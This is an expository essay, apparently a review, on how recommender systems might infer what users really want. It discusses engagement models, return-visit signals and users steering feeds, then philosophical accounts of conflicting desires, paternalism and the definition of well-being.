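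*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) compares behavioural data with sonar. A submarine's crew can work out a distance from the time a pulse of sound takes to return only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salt affect the speed of sound in water. Without that knowledge, more pulses would not help. Similarly, inferring a state of mind from behaviour requires a theory of how states of mind produce behaviour. AI researchers have proved a more general theorem about inferring preferences from imperfect choices, which suggests the same conclusion. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) argues that modern algorithms are accurate, but that psychological biases affect the behaviour they learn from.

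*The Inversion Problem* proposes that services could do better by comparing quick actions, such as clicks, with more deliberate ones, such as reading an article to the end or commenting on it. Where the two differ, the user probably acted on impulse, and the service could give the deliberate actions more weight. But as Kleinberg et al. point out, "less prone to bias" is still not "unbiased", and going beyond the most deliberate action on record requires a psychological model that nobody has yet built. Comments are also a questionable example, because replies take more effort than likes but were a worse guide to people's values in Epstein and colleagues' data.

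### Watching who comes back

A user in the model may stay too long because of system 1, but only system 2 opens the app. The number of visitors therefore carries information that the length of their visits does not. Suppose users have different things to do with their evening, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, while v is 2 and q is 0.8. With p at zero, everybody comes and views five items. With p at 0.8, visitors view nine items each, but only about 41% of people still come, since those with something better to do stay away. Total viewing falls by about a quarter, although a team that looked only at visit length would see an improvement.

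Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, take this idea further. The four researchers, all at Meta, object that people don't simply either use a service or quit; they come more often or less often. In their model each visit makes another one more likely for a while, and the effect has two parts. One depends on how moreish the items were and fades fast. The other depends on how useful they were and fades slowly. The rate at which a user returns is

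μ + Σ (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

where μ is the user's ordinary rate of visiting, the sum runs over all past visits, and s is the time since each one. The numbers a₁ and a₂ stand for the pull of moreishness and of usefulness in what the user saw, and β₁ and β₂ for how quickly each pull fades. In most of their simulations β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1. If the unit of time is a day, 2% of the moreish pull is left after one day, compared with 37% of the useful pull. Someone who comes back within the hour may be acting on either, but someone who comes back three days later probably found the visit useful.

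Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough visits a service can separate the two parts, provided they fade at different rates. They also tested the method on simulated users. Ranking by the usefulness it recovered gave users the highest utility possible in the simulation, while ranking by usefulness and moreishness together gave them little more than half of that once the two conflicted even slightly. But the researchers generated the data from the same model they were fitting, so the test shows only that the method works if the model is true. The method also needs a lot of data. One experiment used about a million visits by a single simulated user, which would take someone who opens an app ten times a day 280 years. A real service would have to pool data from people with similar tastes, as the paper suggests.

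The assumption about fading is harder to accept. When both pulls last equally long, the method can't distinguish them, and Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. Yet the payment experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that habit can bring people back for weeks, regardless of what they got out of their visits. The students who would have paid to rid their campus of TikTok also kept returning to it for fear of missing out. Agarwal and colleagues expect return visits to be generally a better guide than engagement, which is plausible, but they warn that a service could also raise its number of daily users by making each session leave them wanting more.

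### Adding a few answers

A service could sometimes find out what users want by asking a single question. The user of the moreish feed in the table wanted to view five items and viewed ten. If she says so in a survey, the service can set p/(1 − p) equal to the five extra items and find that p is 5/6. The service could also ask people after each visit how satisfied they were and compare their answers with the length of the visit. If satisfaction keeps rising with length, the feed is probably more like salad. If it rises and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the service then help people to stop. They don't recommend minimising regretted time as a goal, because regretted time is also zero for someone who never visits.

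Surveys reach few people, but their answers may be enough to interpret the behaviour of many. Kleinberg et al. imagine a "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats, so the small bags of Doritos someone buys to limit temptation gradually give way to large ones. A survey might find that 50-year-old owners deeply regret eating more than a handful a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less. The pantry's maker could then apply this finding to millions of customers it never surveyed. This assumes that people with similar records have similar regrets, and that the pattern doesn't change over time. Age and sport may predict regret fairly well for snacks. For a feed, regret could depend on something that services don't record, such as whether the user has an exam tomorrow.

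It also assumes that the answers come from the reflective side. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) assumes less. It splits the appeal of each item into "enrichment", its inherent value to the user, and "temptation", its pull regardless of that value, so it does not need to split the user into two selves. Ratings may reflect both properties, as long as they give more weight to enrichment than choices do. If someone rates documentaries highly but seldom picks one, the ratings and choices together then reveal something that neither shows alone.

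Knowing which items enrich people doesn't yet tell a service what to recommend. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it four months later, unwatched. (The same researcher finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.) Suppose that a viewer's choices give enrichment a weight of 0.3 and temptation 0.7:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull on the viewer |
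|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Scrolling on the phone | 1 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Good drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The viewer gets 6 if the service recommends the drama, but if it recommends only the documentary, the viewer picks up the phone and gets 1. For a student who ought to be revising, the best recommendation may be something dull, or nothing. Anwar and colleagues found that their method did better than ranking by choices alone or by enrichment alone, in simulations and on data from MovieLens, a film-rating site. To use the method, a service needs some idea of what its users would otherwise be doing, which it can't see.

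### Users who steer

People often know that a feed reacts to what they do, and some scroll quickly past a post to avoid getting more like it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much patience this takes. In its model, system 2 decides whether to start on a recommendation and system 1 decides how long to stay on it. The algorithm maximises engagement, unlike the service in the original model.

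One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The songs keep her listening for longer, so the algorithm has a reason to play them. She can change its mind only by turning them down, and that costs her something, since she does like them. Say that a calm track is worth 10 to her at work and one of the singer's songs 9. Refusing a song loses her 9 now and gains her 1 on each later track, so it pays off only if she looks more than ten tracks ahead, counting the one she refused. In general she must look further ahead than

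value of the better item ÷ (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

If the song were worth only 5, two tracks would be enough. So steering takes the most patience when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, though that is also when she loses the least on each track by giving in. The formula applies when other listeners have led the algorithm to predict that she'll want the singer. If enough listeners share her wish for calm music, she can get it with less sacrifice.

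When an algorithm offers a singer's songs, a user who doesn't look far enough ahead plays them all. The service can't tell her from a fan who wanted to hear that singer all along, because their listening records look the same.

A button that takes a little effort to press would help. Suppose that pressing it reduces her utility by 0.5 and that the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm tracks do. By Shirali's formula, the horizon she needs falls from ten tracks to six. She can now signal her wishes with the click, so she can keep playing some of the songs without misleading the algorithm. X's "not interested" button is a signal of this kind, so it makes sense that X gives it a large weight. But Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has full information about their strategies. Few users bother with settings, as Vendrov and Nixon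 noted. The listener may also want the singer in the evening, when her refusals from the morning would be misleading, so she may have to repeat some of the work.

### The reflective side and its foresight

The original model contains no data, so it shows that a well-meaning service could go badly wrong, but not how often this happens. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of app use. If that share of each visit belonged to the second phase, the user in the example (with v at 2 and q at 0.8) would view about 7.2 items and get a utility of about 2.8. That is a serious loss compared with a utility of 5, but well short of the tipping point.

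Even this arithmetic depends on counting only system 2's utility and ignoring any pleasure system 1 takes in an item. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, which is a choice rather than a derived result. If each of the five extra items in the moreish feed gave the user pleasure worth 1, counting that pleasure would cancel the cost of staying and make the visit worth 5 instead of 0. Philosophers dispute whether a person's reflective side deserves this authority. Even researchers who want to infer mental states are wary here, and Kleinberg et al. concede in a note that nobody can hope to measure "true preferences (whatever that may even mean)". Whatever the answer, the measurement problem remains, because the length of a visit doesn't show how much pleasure the extra items gave either.

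The model also leaves out habit, as its authors acknowledge. It assumes that users don't change from one evening to the next and that all items are drawn at random from the same stock. If an evening of moreish items made it harder to stop the next evening, p would gradually rise without any change to the feed.

The assumption that system 2 foresees what system 1 will do matters most for the cold-turkey exit. Suppose that p is really 0.9 but the user believes it is 0.8. She expects a utility of 1, so she opens the app. On average she stays for 14 items and ends up with a utility of −4. If she still believes p is 0.8 the next day, she'll come back, and the service will count her return as a sign that she liked it.

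Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set limits on their own use, so people do have some foresight. In the model, users don't need to know p, but they do need to estimate accurately how much a visit will be worth to them. They might learn that from earlier evenings, but a service that keeps testing changes to its feed keeps changing what they would have to learn.

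## When a person's wishes conflict, which of them is what the person wants?

Kleinberg and colleagues treated a person's reflective preferences as what the person wants. Philosophers and economists were arguing about that choice long before feeds existed, and they still disagree.

Ruth, a hypothetical user of a video site, says in a survey that she wants documentaries because she would like to educate herself. She follows three documentary channels and has saved forty films to watch later. At nine every evening she opens the site and watches baking videos for about an hour. She meant what she said in the survey, and nobody tricks her into watching the baking videos. The site has to choose what to put in the one large space at the top of her homepage.

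### Going by what she does

The simplest answer is that Ruth wants the baking videos. She can say that she wants to learn about the Ottoman Empire without giving anything up, whereas she gives up an hour to watch an hour of baking videos. People also pick up ideals from parents and friends, and sometimes hold them mainly because they enjoy being people with ideals. In *Moral Worth* (2002), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly takes an example from Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*. After an unhappy love affair and a long illness, Emma Bovary sews clothes for the poor and sends firewood to women in childbirth, but she loses interest in orphans as soon as she has a new lover. Arpaly suggests that Emma was in love with the romance of morality more than with morality. Ruth may likewise enjoy thinking of herself as an educated woman, in which case saving forty films has already given her most of what she wanted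 from them.

Some philosophers hold that a person's conduct shows what she truly cares about, whether or not she has endorsed it or even knows about it. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* calls these views "anti-reflectivist". We often judge our friends this way, and think more of a friend who drives us to the airport at five in the morning than of one who says how much we mean to him.

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish two reasons for respecting people's choices. The usual one is that a choice reveals the chooser's objectives, which is open to Sen's objection that people also choose from duty or habit. The other is that choices should guide us "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". On this view, a waiter should bring a customer the soup she ordered, whatever her reason for ordering it.

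But Ruth makes a choice when she saves a film on Sunday, just as she does when she presses play on Tuesday night. Bernheim and Rangel describe a disagreement over which kind of choice to trust. Some people trust the choice made in advance, because temptation hasn't yet interfered with it. Others trust the choice made in the moment, because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. The site could ask Ruth which of her choices should count, but she would have to answer before nine o'clock. Her answer would be another choice made in advance, so using it to decide between the two would hardly be impartial. The site would still need a reason to trust that answer over a choice she makes in the moment.

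Counting Ruth's choices doesn't settle what she wants either. She has picked baking on hundreds of evenings and documentaries on perhaps thirty Sundays, but people may make their best decisions in rare conditions. A feed that learns from everything she plays in effect counts her choices this way.

Bernheim and Rangel propose to follow a person's choices as far as they agree. Suppose the site also carries celebrity gossip, and Ruth ranks the three kinds of video differently at different times:

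| When she chooses | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday afternoon, for the week ahead | Documentary | Baking | Gossip |
| Nine in the evening | Baking | Gossip | Documentary |

Under their rule, roughly, one option beats another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Ruth never picks gossip when she could have baking, so baking beats gossip. Her choice between documentaries and baking changes from Sunday to the evening, so neither beats the other, and the same is true of documentaries and gossip. The site should therefore never put gossip in the top space when it has a baking video to offer, but the rule allows either baking or a documentary there.

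The two economists prove that rankings of this kind never form a cycle, and that no other rule can tell more options apart without overruling some choice. This is a real achievement because the rule works even for people whose choices are thoroughly inconsistent. But it doesn't favor baking, although believers in choice might have expected it to. Favoring baking would require a reason to count Tuesday night's choice and ignore Sunday's, and that reason can't be that people's choices deserve respect.

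### Wanting to want

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures because they have wishes about their own wishes. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch a video. A second-order desire is a desire to have or be rid of another desire. Levine gives the example, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will*, of someone who wants a chocolate chip cookie and wishes that he didn't. If he eats the cookie he acts freely, but he may still lack what Frankfurt called freedom of the will, which is being "free to want what he wants to want".

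Frankfurt describes an addict who craves a drug but also wants to stop, and who wants to act on the desire to stop. If he takes the drug anyway, he can reasonably say that he didn't really want it. Another addict might have the same two desires and not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt called this second addict a "wanton". Both may take the drug equally often, so a record of their doses would not tell them apart. Many of the people who set limits on their own apps in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were presumably like the first addict in siding against one of their own desires, though with much less at stake.

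Ruth's survey answer doesn't show whether she wants one of her desires to prevail over the other. Frankfurt pointed out that someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving so that he can understand his patients, but have no wish to take the drug. Similarly, Ruth may wish she liked documentaries without wanting to spend her evenings watching them. To find out, the site would have to ask whether, when she feels like watching a baking video at nine o'clock, she wishes she wouldn't act on that feeling. If she says no, she isn't in conflict with herself and just wants to do more in an evening than she has time for.

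If she says yes, going by what she endorses seems to give a clear answer. But in 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and asked what makes it more the person's own than the craving it opposes. Ruth might also have a third-order desire to be less strict with herself about television. Frankfurt had tried to stop this regress by saying that a person commits decisively to one of her desires, but Watson called this arbitrary. Bernheim and Rangel found much the same regress in choices between choices.

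Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his account of this commitment was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt then suggested that a desire is a person's own when she is satisfied with it, meaning she feels no restlessness to change it. That stops the regress, but it may not single out Ruth's wish for documentaries as her own. If she is content during her hour of baking and thinks about documentaries only when somebody asks, she is more satisfied with her habit than with her ideal.

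### A better-informed Ruth

Ruth could also be mistaken about what she would like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that the two of them are incompatible, and a person who has never tried pineapple but would love it. The woman is mistaken in what she wishes for, while the other person has no wish for something he would enjoy. The woman may still be mistaken even if she chooses the marriage and endorses her wish for it.

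The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that the desires that count are those that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. To apply this test, Ruth would repeatedly picture how she feels at ten o'clock after each kind of video and how much of a documentary she remembers a week later. If her wish for documentaries faded as she did so, it would not count.

In 1986, Peter Railton changed the test to ask what a person's fully informed self would want for the person as she actually is. A fully informed Ruth would have no use for a documentary about the Ottoman Empire because she'd already know everything in it, but she might still want the actual Ruth to watch one. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses a version in which something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation,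 would want me to want it. Railton's own example was Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

This account is attractive because it explains how Ruth could be wrong about her own good without bringing in anyone else's values, since the adviser is Ruth herself, knowing more facts. Similar ideas appear in Vendrov and Nixon's wish that recommenders would follow "extrapolated volition" and in some proposals for giving AI systems human values.

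The first problem is how much the adviser would have to know. On full-information accounts, she comprehends the possible ways of living "both intellectually and imaginatively", as Norlin (1995) puts it in a review of the philosopher Connie Rosati's work. Descriptions would not be enough, since nobody learns the taste of pineapple by reading about it. The adviser needs to know what it would be like for Ruth to spend ten years becoming an amateur historian, and what it would be like for her to spend them happily making better and better bread.

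One person may not be able to know both what the historian's life is like and what the baker's is like. Someone meeting a subject for the first time doesn't know what comes next, and a seasoned historian can't get that experience back. The baker's life may be peaceful partly because she never wonders about the Ottomans. Rosati and Sobel both doubted that a single mind could take in all the lives a person might lead, and Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is "unworkable".

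Suppose the adviser lives the lives one after another instead. The earlier lives will then affect how she judges the later ones, and she may prefer whichever of history and baking she tries second. Wiping her memory after each life could prevent this, but to compare the lives she must eventually remember them all together, which is what seemed impossible to begin with. She could also rely on notes she wrote during each life. But her tastes and standards would have differed from one life to the next, so she would need a further standard to decide between the notes.

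Even if some adviser could do all this, she might no longer be a good judge of Ruth's life. Rosati argued that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and someone who has lived through thousands of lives may care about little that matters to Ruth. She might find the documentaries and the cakes too trivial to have an opinion on. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* points out that such accounts first appealed to people because they base the value of a life on ends that are not alien to the person living it.

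Rosati also objected that these accounts identify a person with whatever currently moves her, although she may have ideals that conflict with it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals are part of what moves her. Ruth's case makes this reply hard to judge, because her wish to be educated has moved her to save forty films but never yet to watch one in the evening.

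The forum post *Against utilitarianism* touches on another puzzle, which is why information should matter at all. If the adviser's knowledge helps her detect what is good for Ruth, then it was already good for Ruth, and the adviser's wishes did not make it so. If there was nothing to detect, it's unclear why an informed wish should be better than an ignorant one. The pineapple example suggests a plausible answer, which is that people wish for a thing as they picture it, so someone with a false picture may not want the real thing. This answer requires only a true picture of the options at hand.

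Ruth could get such a picture by watching a few documentaries at nine o'clock and seeing how she likes them. She doesn't need to live every possible life. The objections are much stronger against full information as a definition of her good than against the ordinary advice to try something before deciding.

Shemmer adds that even a perfect adviser can't reasonably want Ruth to want something that it would be irrational for her to want, so the advice depends on what the adviser could reliably convey. Suppose the adviser knows that a dull-looking film about drainage would lead Ruth to a career she loves. If Ruth could never have grounds to believe this, the adviser can't reasonably want her to want the film. A recommender can convey even less, since it usually has only a title and a small picture.

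### Correcting mistakes

Economists have their own version of the informed self. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudges", argued that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They thought a planner should work out what people would have chosen without these limits and steer them towards it. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this method, which they call preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

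Bernheim and Rangel's version is more cautious. They disregard a choice only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, and they take no position on whether she has a "true" utility underneath. They define a mistake as a choice made under such a misunderstanding and contradicted by choices made without one. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps into the path of a car coming from the right. His choice to step out isn't evidence that he wanted to be run over.

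By this standard, the site should ignore an evening when Ruth clicked on a cake and got an advertisement for a mixer. It should also ignore the films she saved thinking they were half an hour long, if they are actually three hours long. It should still count her ordinary evenings, because she knows what a baking video is. Bernheim and Rangel do exclude some choices by addicts, citing evidence from neuroscience that drug cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. Excluding Ruth's ordinary evenings would require comparable evidence about baking videos.

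Infante and colleagues think the more ambitious purifiers are looking for something that may not exist. In an experiment they describe, students who had to choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned the mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. The two prices seem inconsistent, and nothing in the experiment shows which is the mistake. In another experiment, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later, and picked more unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. So choices made well in advance also depend on the chooser's state at the time, and Ruth's Sunday list might look different if she wrote it on a Friday night.

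They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. Unless some formula converts pleasure into health, he may still find no rational way to rank one above the other. He feels the same pull as Joe towards the more prominent option, and following it breaks no rule of reasoning. If so, removing all of Joe's errors would not uncover a fixed preference between cake and fruit.

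On this diagnosis, the purifiers picture each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, but offer no psychology of that agent. Identifying the agent with system 2, or reflective thinking, doesn't solve the problem. Infante and colleagues note that reflective thinking probably evolved later than automatic thinking and supports it, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences on its own. The same objection applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which system 2 has a definite value for every item.

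*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing rational procedures from rational structure. An observer can ask whether a person's attitudes fit together without assuming she has a flawless reasoner inside her. This seems to answer the charge of bad psychology, but it does not solve the cafeteria problem. Ruth could make her attitudes fit together by giving up either the baking videos or the idea that she ought to watch documentaries.

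Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, as when a household pays more than it needs to for identical electricity. Their argument shows only that a settled preference may be missing. If Ruth thought about it for an afternoon, she might reach a firm preference. Infante and colleagues also don't object to an economist adjusting inconsistent choices to fit a model, provided he doesn't claim to have discovered what people really want. A site could likewise adopt one documentary for every four baking videos as a working rule.

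### When the considered judgment is the worse one

The objections to reflection so far have been that it may be insincere, ill-informed or undecided. Arpaly argues that a sincere and settled judgment can also be a worse guide than the impulse it condemns. Her main example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, a boy in Missouri before the Civil War who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Everyone Huck knows regards helping a slave escape as theft. He thinks it over, finds no excuse for himself and decides to turn Jim in. But when two armed slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't bring himself to tell the truth. He says the man is white, and despises himself for his weakness.

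Philosophers call acting against one's own best judgment akrasia, and Arpaly calls Huck's case "inverse akrasia" because he does the right thing by acting against his. On her reading, Huck has been noticing for weeks that Jim talks, worries and jokes much as he does, and has come to see Jim as a person without ever putting it into words. That is an excellent reason not to betray Jim, and it stops Huck even though it contradicts his official beliefs. Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him but tears it up, whereas a service that followed only Huck's considered judgments would have sent it.

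Ruth's evenings are not a moral matter, but another of Arpaly's examples, discussed in *Acting rationally* (2019), is closer to her situation. Emily has always judged that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. In the programme she grows restless and sad because the research doesn't suit her talents and the people who thrive there are quite unlike her. Given what she wants from life, these are good reasons to feel that way. She registers all this but leaves it out when she deliberates. One day she quits on impulse, calls herself lazy, and feels relieved. Arpaly thinks quitting was the rational thing to do.

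Ruth may have left things out of her considered judgment too. Perhaps she reads reports all day and can't follow a narrator by nine o'clock. Perhaps she makes a loaf every Saturday and is learning a great deal, but doesn't count it as education because her school never taught it. A service that hid the baking videos out of respect for her judgment would stop her from acting on these reasons, and would lose the evidence that her judgment was wrong.

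Someone may be more rational if she goes against her best judgment, even though nobody can follow "Go against your best judgment" as an instruction. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) makes this point using Arpaly's distinction between an account of rationality and an instruction manual, in reply to the objection that a person can only go by her best guess about what to do. A service can follow the instruction, because it can show Ruth baking videos against her stated judgment, but it usually has no way of knowing when it should.

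Impulses don't deserve blanket trust. Jonathan Bennett, who brought Huck into the debate with *Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* in 1974, also described a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. Sympathy makes her want to keep holding him, but she rightly judges that she should hand him over. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that the end of the novel undermines Arpaly's reading. After the encounter with the slave hunters, Huck decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do "whichever come handiest at the time". He later helps Tom Sawyer keep Jim locked in a cabin for three weeks as a game. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and Huck is pleased with how well it worked. Clarke concludes that Huck needed to deliberate more, because only deliberation could have led him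 to question what he had grown up believing.

Clarke may well be right about the novel, but Emily's case doesn't depend on it, and most people know someone whose conduct is more sensible than his opinions. The examples suggest that whether impulse or reflection has authority depends on which of them is responding to good reasons. This is a problem for anyone designing a feed, because neither a viewing record nor a ticked box in a survey contains the person's reasons.

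### Paternalism and the top of the page

If the site decides that documentaries would be better for Ruth and fills her homepage with them, she can accuse it of paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Thoma (2020) notes that traditional welfare economics is attractive partly because it is humble about other people's interests. Preference purification can also look humble, because the planner claims only to correct errors. Infante and colleagues contrast this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child is making no mistake, because the chocolate really is delicious, and the parent openly overrules him. A site that labels Ruth's choice of baking videos an error can overrule her without admitting it.

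Sunstein and Thaler reply that nobody in the planner's position can avoid influencing people. Their example is a cafeteria director who knows that customers take more of whatever is most prominent. She can't simply give them what they would have chosen on their own, because what they choose depends on where she puts the food. Sunstein and Thaler therefore argue that she may as well arrange it to do the customers the most good.

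The same is true of a ranked feed, and the effect is stronger if people seldom scroll far. Showing the newest videos first favours channels that upload constantly. A random order gives the most space to whatever kind of video is most common. Even an empty page with a search box favours things Ruth can already name. Any design the site chooses will influence her, including ranking by engagement.

Some arrangements are more paternalistic than others. Hausman and Brynn Welch object to nudges that exploit flaws in people's decision-making, even for their benefit, because such nudges, unlike rational persuasion, reduce people's control over their own evaluations. The site's designers could remind Ruth that she has forty saved films and ask whether she would like one tonight, or they could move the baking videos to the bottom of the page and hope that she gives up looking. She might watch the same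 number of documentaries either way, but only the reminder leaves the decision with her.

Infante and colleagues also find a weakness in the cafeteria argument. It starts from the claim that customers have no firm preferences, since the display changes what they pick. But the director is supposed to make customers better off by their own judgment, and that requires a judgment that doesn't change with the display. If there isn't one, she has no neutral way to display the food and no judgment of theirs to aim at. She can still try to improve their health, but she should then admit that she is applying her own standard.

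Robert Sugden, one of the three, would rather judge an arrangement by what it lets people choose than by how well it satisfies their supposed preferences. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes this as an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, in which arrangements have to be acceptable to each person affected. People may want others to respect their choices even when they know those choices vary with the setting. For Ruth, this means both kinds of video should be easy to reach. That is good advice, but it doesn't settle which video should go at the top of the page.

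### What Ruth would find at nine o'clock

If the site treated Ruth's evening choices as decisive, it would look as it does now, with a baking video in the top space, and the survey would have no effect. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the site could put either a documentary or a baking video there, as long as it dropped the gossip. It would also correct misleading thumbnails and show the length of every film before Ruth saved it, so that more of her choices could count.

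Followers of Frankfurt would have the site ask her whether she wanted to resist her urge to watch baking videos. If she did, it would offer a setting that held them back until she had watched twenty minutes of something else. If she turned the setting on on Sunday, it would take effect the next day, as the limits did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. If she said she didn't want to resist the urge, the site would not change what it showed her in the evenings.

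To learn what Ruth would want if she were better informed, the site might run a trial. With her agreement, it would put documentaries first for two weeks and baking videos first for the next two, then ask her a month later what she remembered and which two-week period she would repeat. She would still be far from fully informed, but she would be comparing two things she had tried. Sugden's version would skip the trial, give her two equally large buttons, one for each kind of video, and treat neither as the right answer.

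If Arpaly is right, a site might try to learn what Ruth gets out of the baking videos. If she keeps pausing them to write down quantities, she is probably using them to learn, and the site could offer her a film about why bread rises. If she lets them run while she folds the laundry, she probably wants company more than instruction, and the site would save a documentary about the Ottoman Empire for a day when she is less tired.

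## Can goals such as self-improvement and fulfilment be defined precisely enough to optimise?

Ruth's conflicting wishes are about what to watch in the evening, but people also have larger hopes, such as getting better at something or having a fulfilling life. To optimise for one of these hopes, a service needs a quantity that rises as a user gets closer to achieving it, and choosing the right quantity depends on what makes a life go well.

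### Three theories and one feed

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, a life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasure and little pain. On desire-fulfilment theories, it goes well if the person gets what they want. On objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's examples included knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent.

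Omar, a hypothetical bus driver, has half an hour before bed. His feed could offer him comedy clips, the rest of a match his team is losing badly, or a talk on how the Moon formed. He would enjoy the comedy. He has always watched his team to the end and wants to do so tonight, though it will make him miserable. He would understand the talk, but he has no particular wish to see it and would find it a little dull. Here are some invented scores out of ten:

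| Item | Pleasure | Fulfilled desire | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clips | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| The losing match | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Talk about the Moon | 4 | 1 | 8 |

A different item ranks first under each theory. Adding up the columns wouldn't settle which item is best, because somebody would first have to decide how much pleasure a point of knowledge is worth.

The theories also call for different evidence. Omar can report his own pleasure, but he may not know whether he has got what he wants. If he wants friends, and the accounts that reply to his posts are bots, he may enjoy the replies and tell a survey that he has made friends, but his desire is unfulfilled. Somebody other than Omar has to set the values in the last column, where astronomy is worth 8 and comedy 2.

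Parfit suspected that each theory captured only part of the truth. Perhaps what is good for people is to have things like knowledge and mutual love while also wanting and enjoying them. On that view none of Omar's options is very good, and the feed should look for a talk about the Moon that makes him laugh.

Psychologists measure well-being with separate questionnaires for its different parts, although philosophers still disagree about what it is. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists three common ones. On the Positive and Negative Affect Scales, people rate how far they have felt interested, excited, distressed or upset over the past week. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, they judge their lives overall by responding to statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". The Scale of Psychological Wellbeing covers purpose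 in life, self-acceptance and relationships with others. Psychologists often call pleasant feeling "hedonic" well-being and a sense of purpose and growth "eudaimonic" well-being, after Aristotle's word for flourishing.

The parents of a newborn could easily score very low on mood and very high on purpose in the same week. A feed optimised for mood might show them something soothing, while one optimised for purpose might show them how other parents got through the first months.

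*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for their users' well-being, recommends the life-satisfaction scale and the PERMA Profiler. The profiler gives separate scores for positive emotion, engagement (here, absorption in an activity rather than clicks), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. These scores don't show how much meaning would make up for a loss of positive emotion.

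### A list of 31 values

Stray and his co-authors, who work at universities, Meta, Google, Spotify, the BBC and elsewhere, tried to make progress without choosing a theory. They merged four lists of values and risks and added ideas from other traditions, such as the feminist ethic of care. About 40 people from member organisations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, then rated and discussed the draft. The final list has 31 values, each with an interpretation, possible ways to measure it, and usually a design that might promote it. Well-being is one entry, alongside privacy, connection, fairness, tradition and environmental sustainability.

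The thirteenth value on the list is self-actualisation and personal growth, which means that a service should "enable users to reach their full potential". One suggested measure is a survey question about how much people learn new things in life, but someone who learns celebrity trivia every night could truthfully give a high answer. One suggested measure of usefulness, the first value on the list, is long-term retention, which companies were already tracking.

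Stray and colleagues say that the list isn't meant to be complete. They don't rank its values, and they say there is no widely agreed process for choosing between values or settling conflicts. Suppose a user asks for dieting videos, and the service can infer that she has an eating disorder, which research suggests such videos make worse. The service could show them to respect her control over the feed, or refuse to protect her mental health. A formula that included all 31 values would need a weight for each. The list doesn't provide those weights, just as users' clicks did not determine whether a reply should weigh 5 or 10.

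### From a definition to a number

A goal can be defined precisely if it is small enough. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) defines the value of a recommended outing as the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there. Suppose dinner at a famous restaurant across town has a benefit of 8 and a travel cost of 5, while a nearby café has a benefit of 6 and a travel cost of 1. A recommender that ranks mainly by enjoyment picks the restaurant, so the user gets a value of 3 instead of 5.

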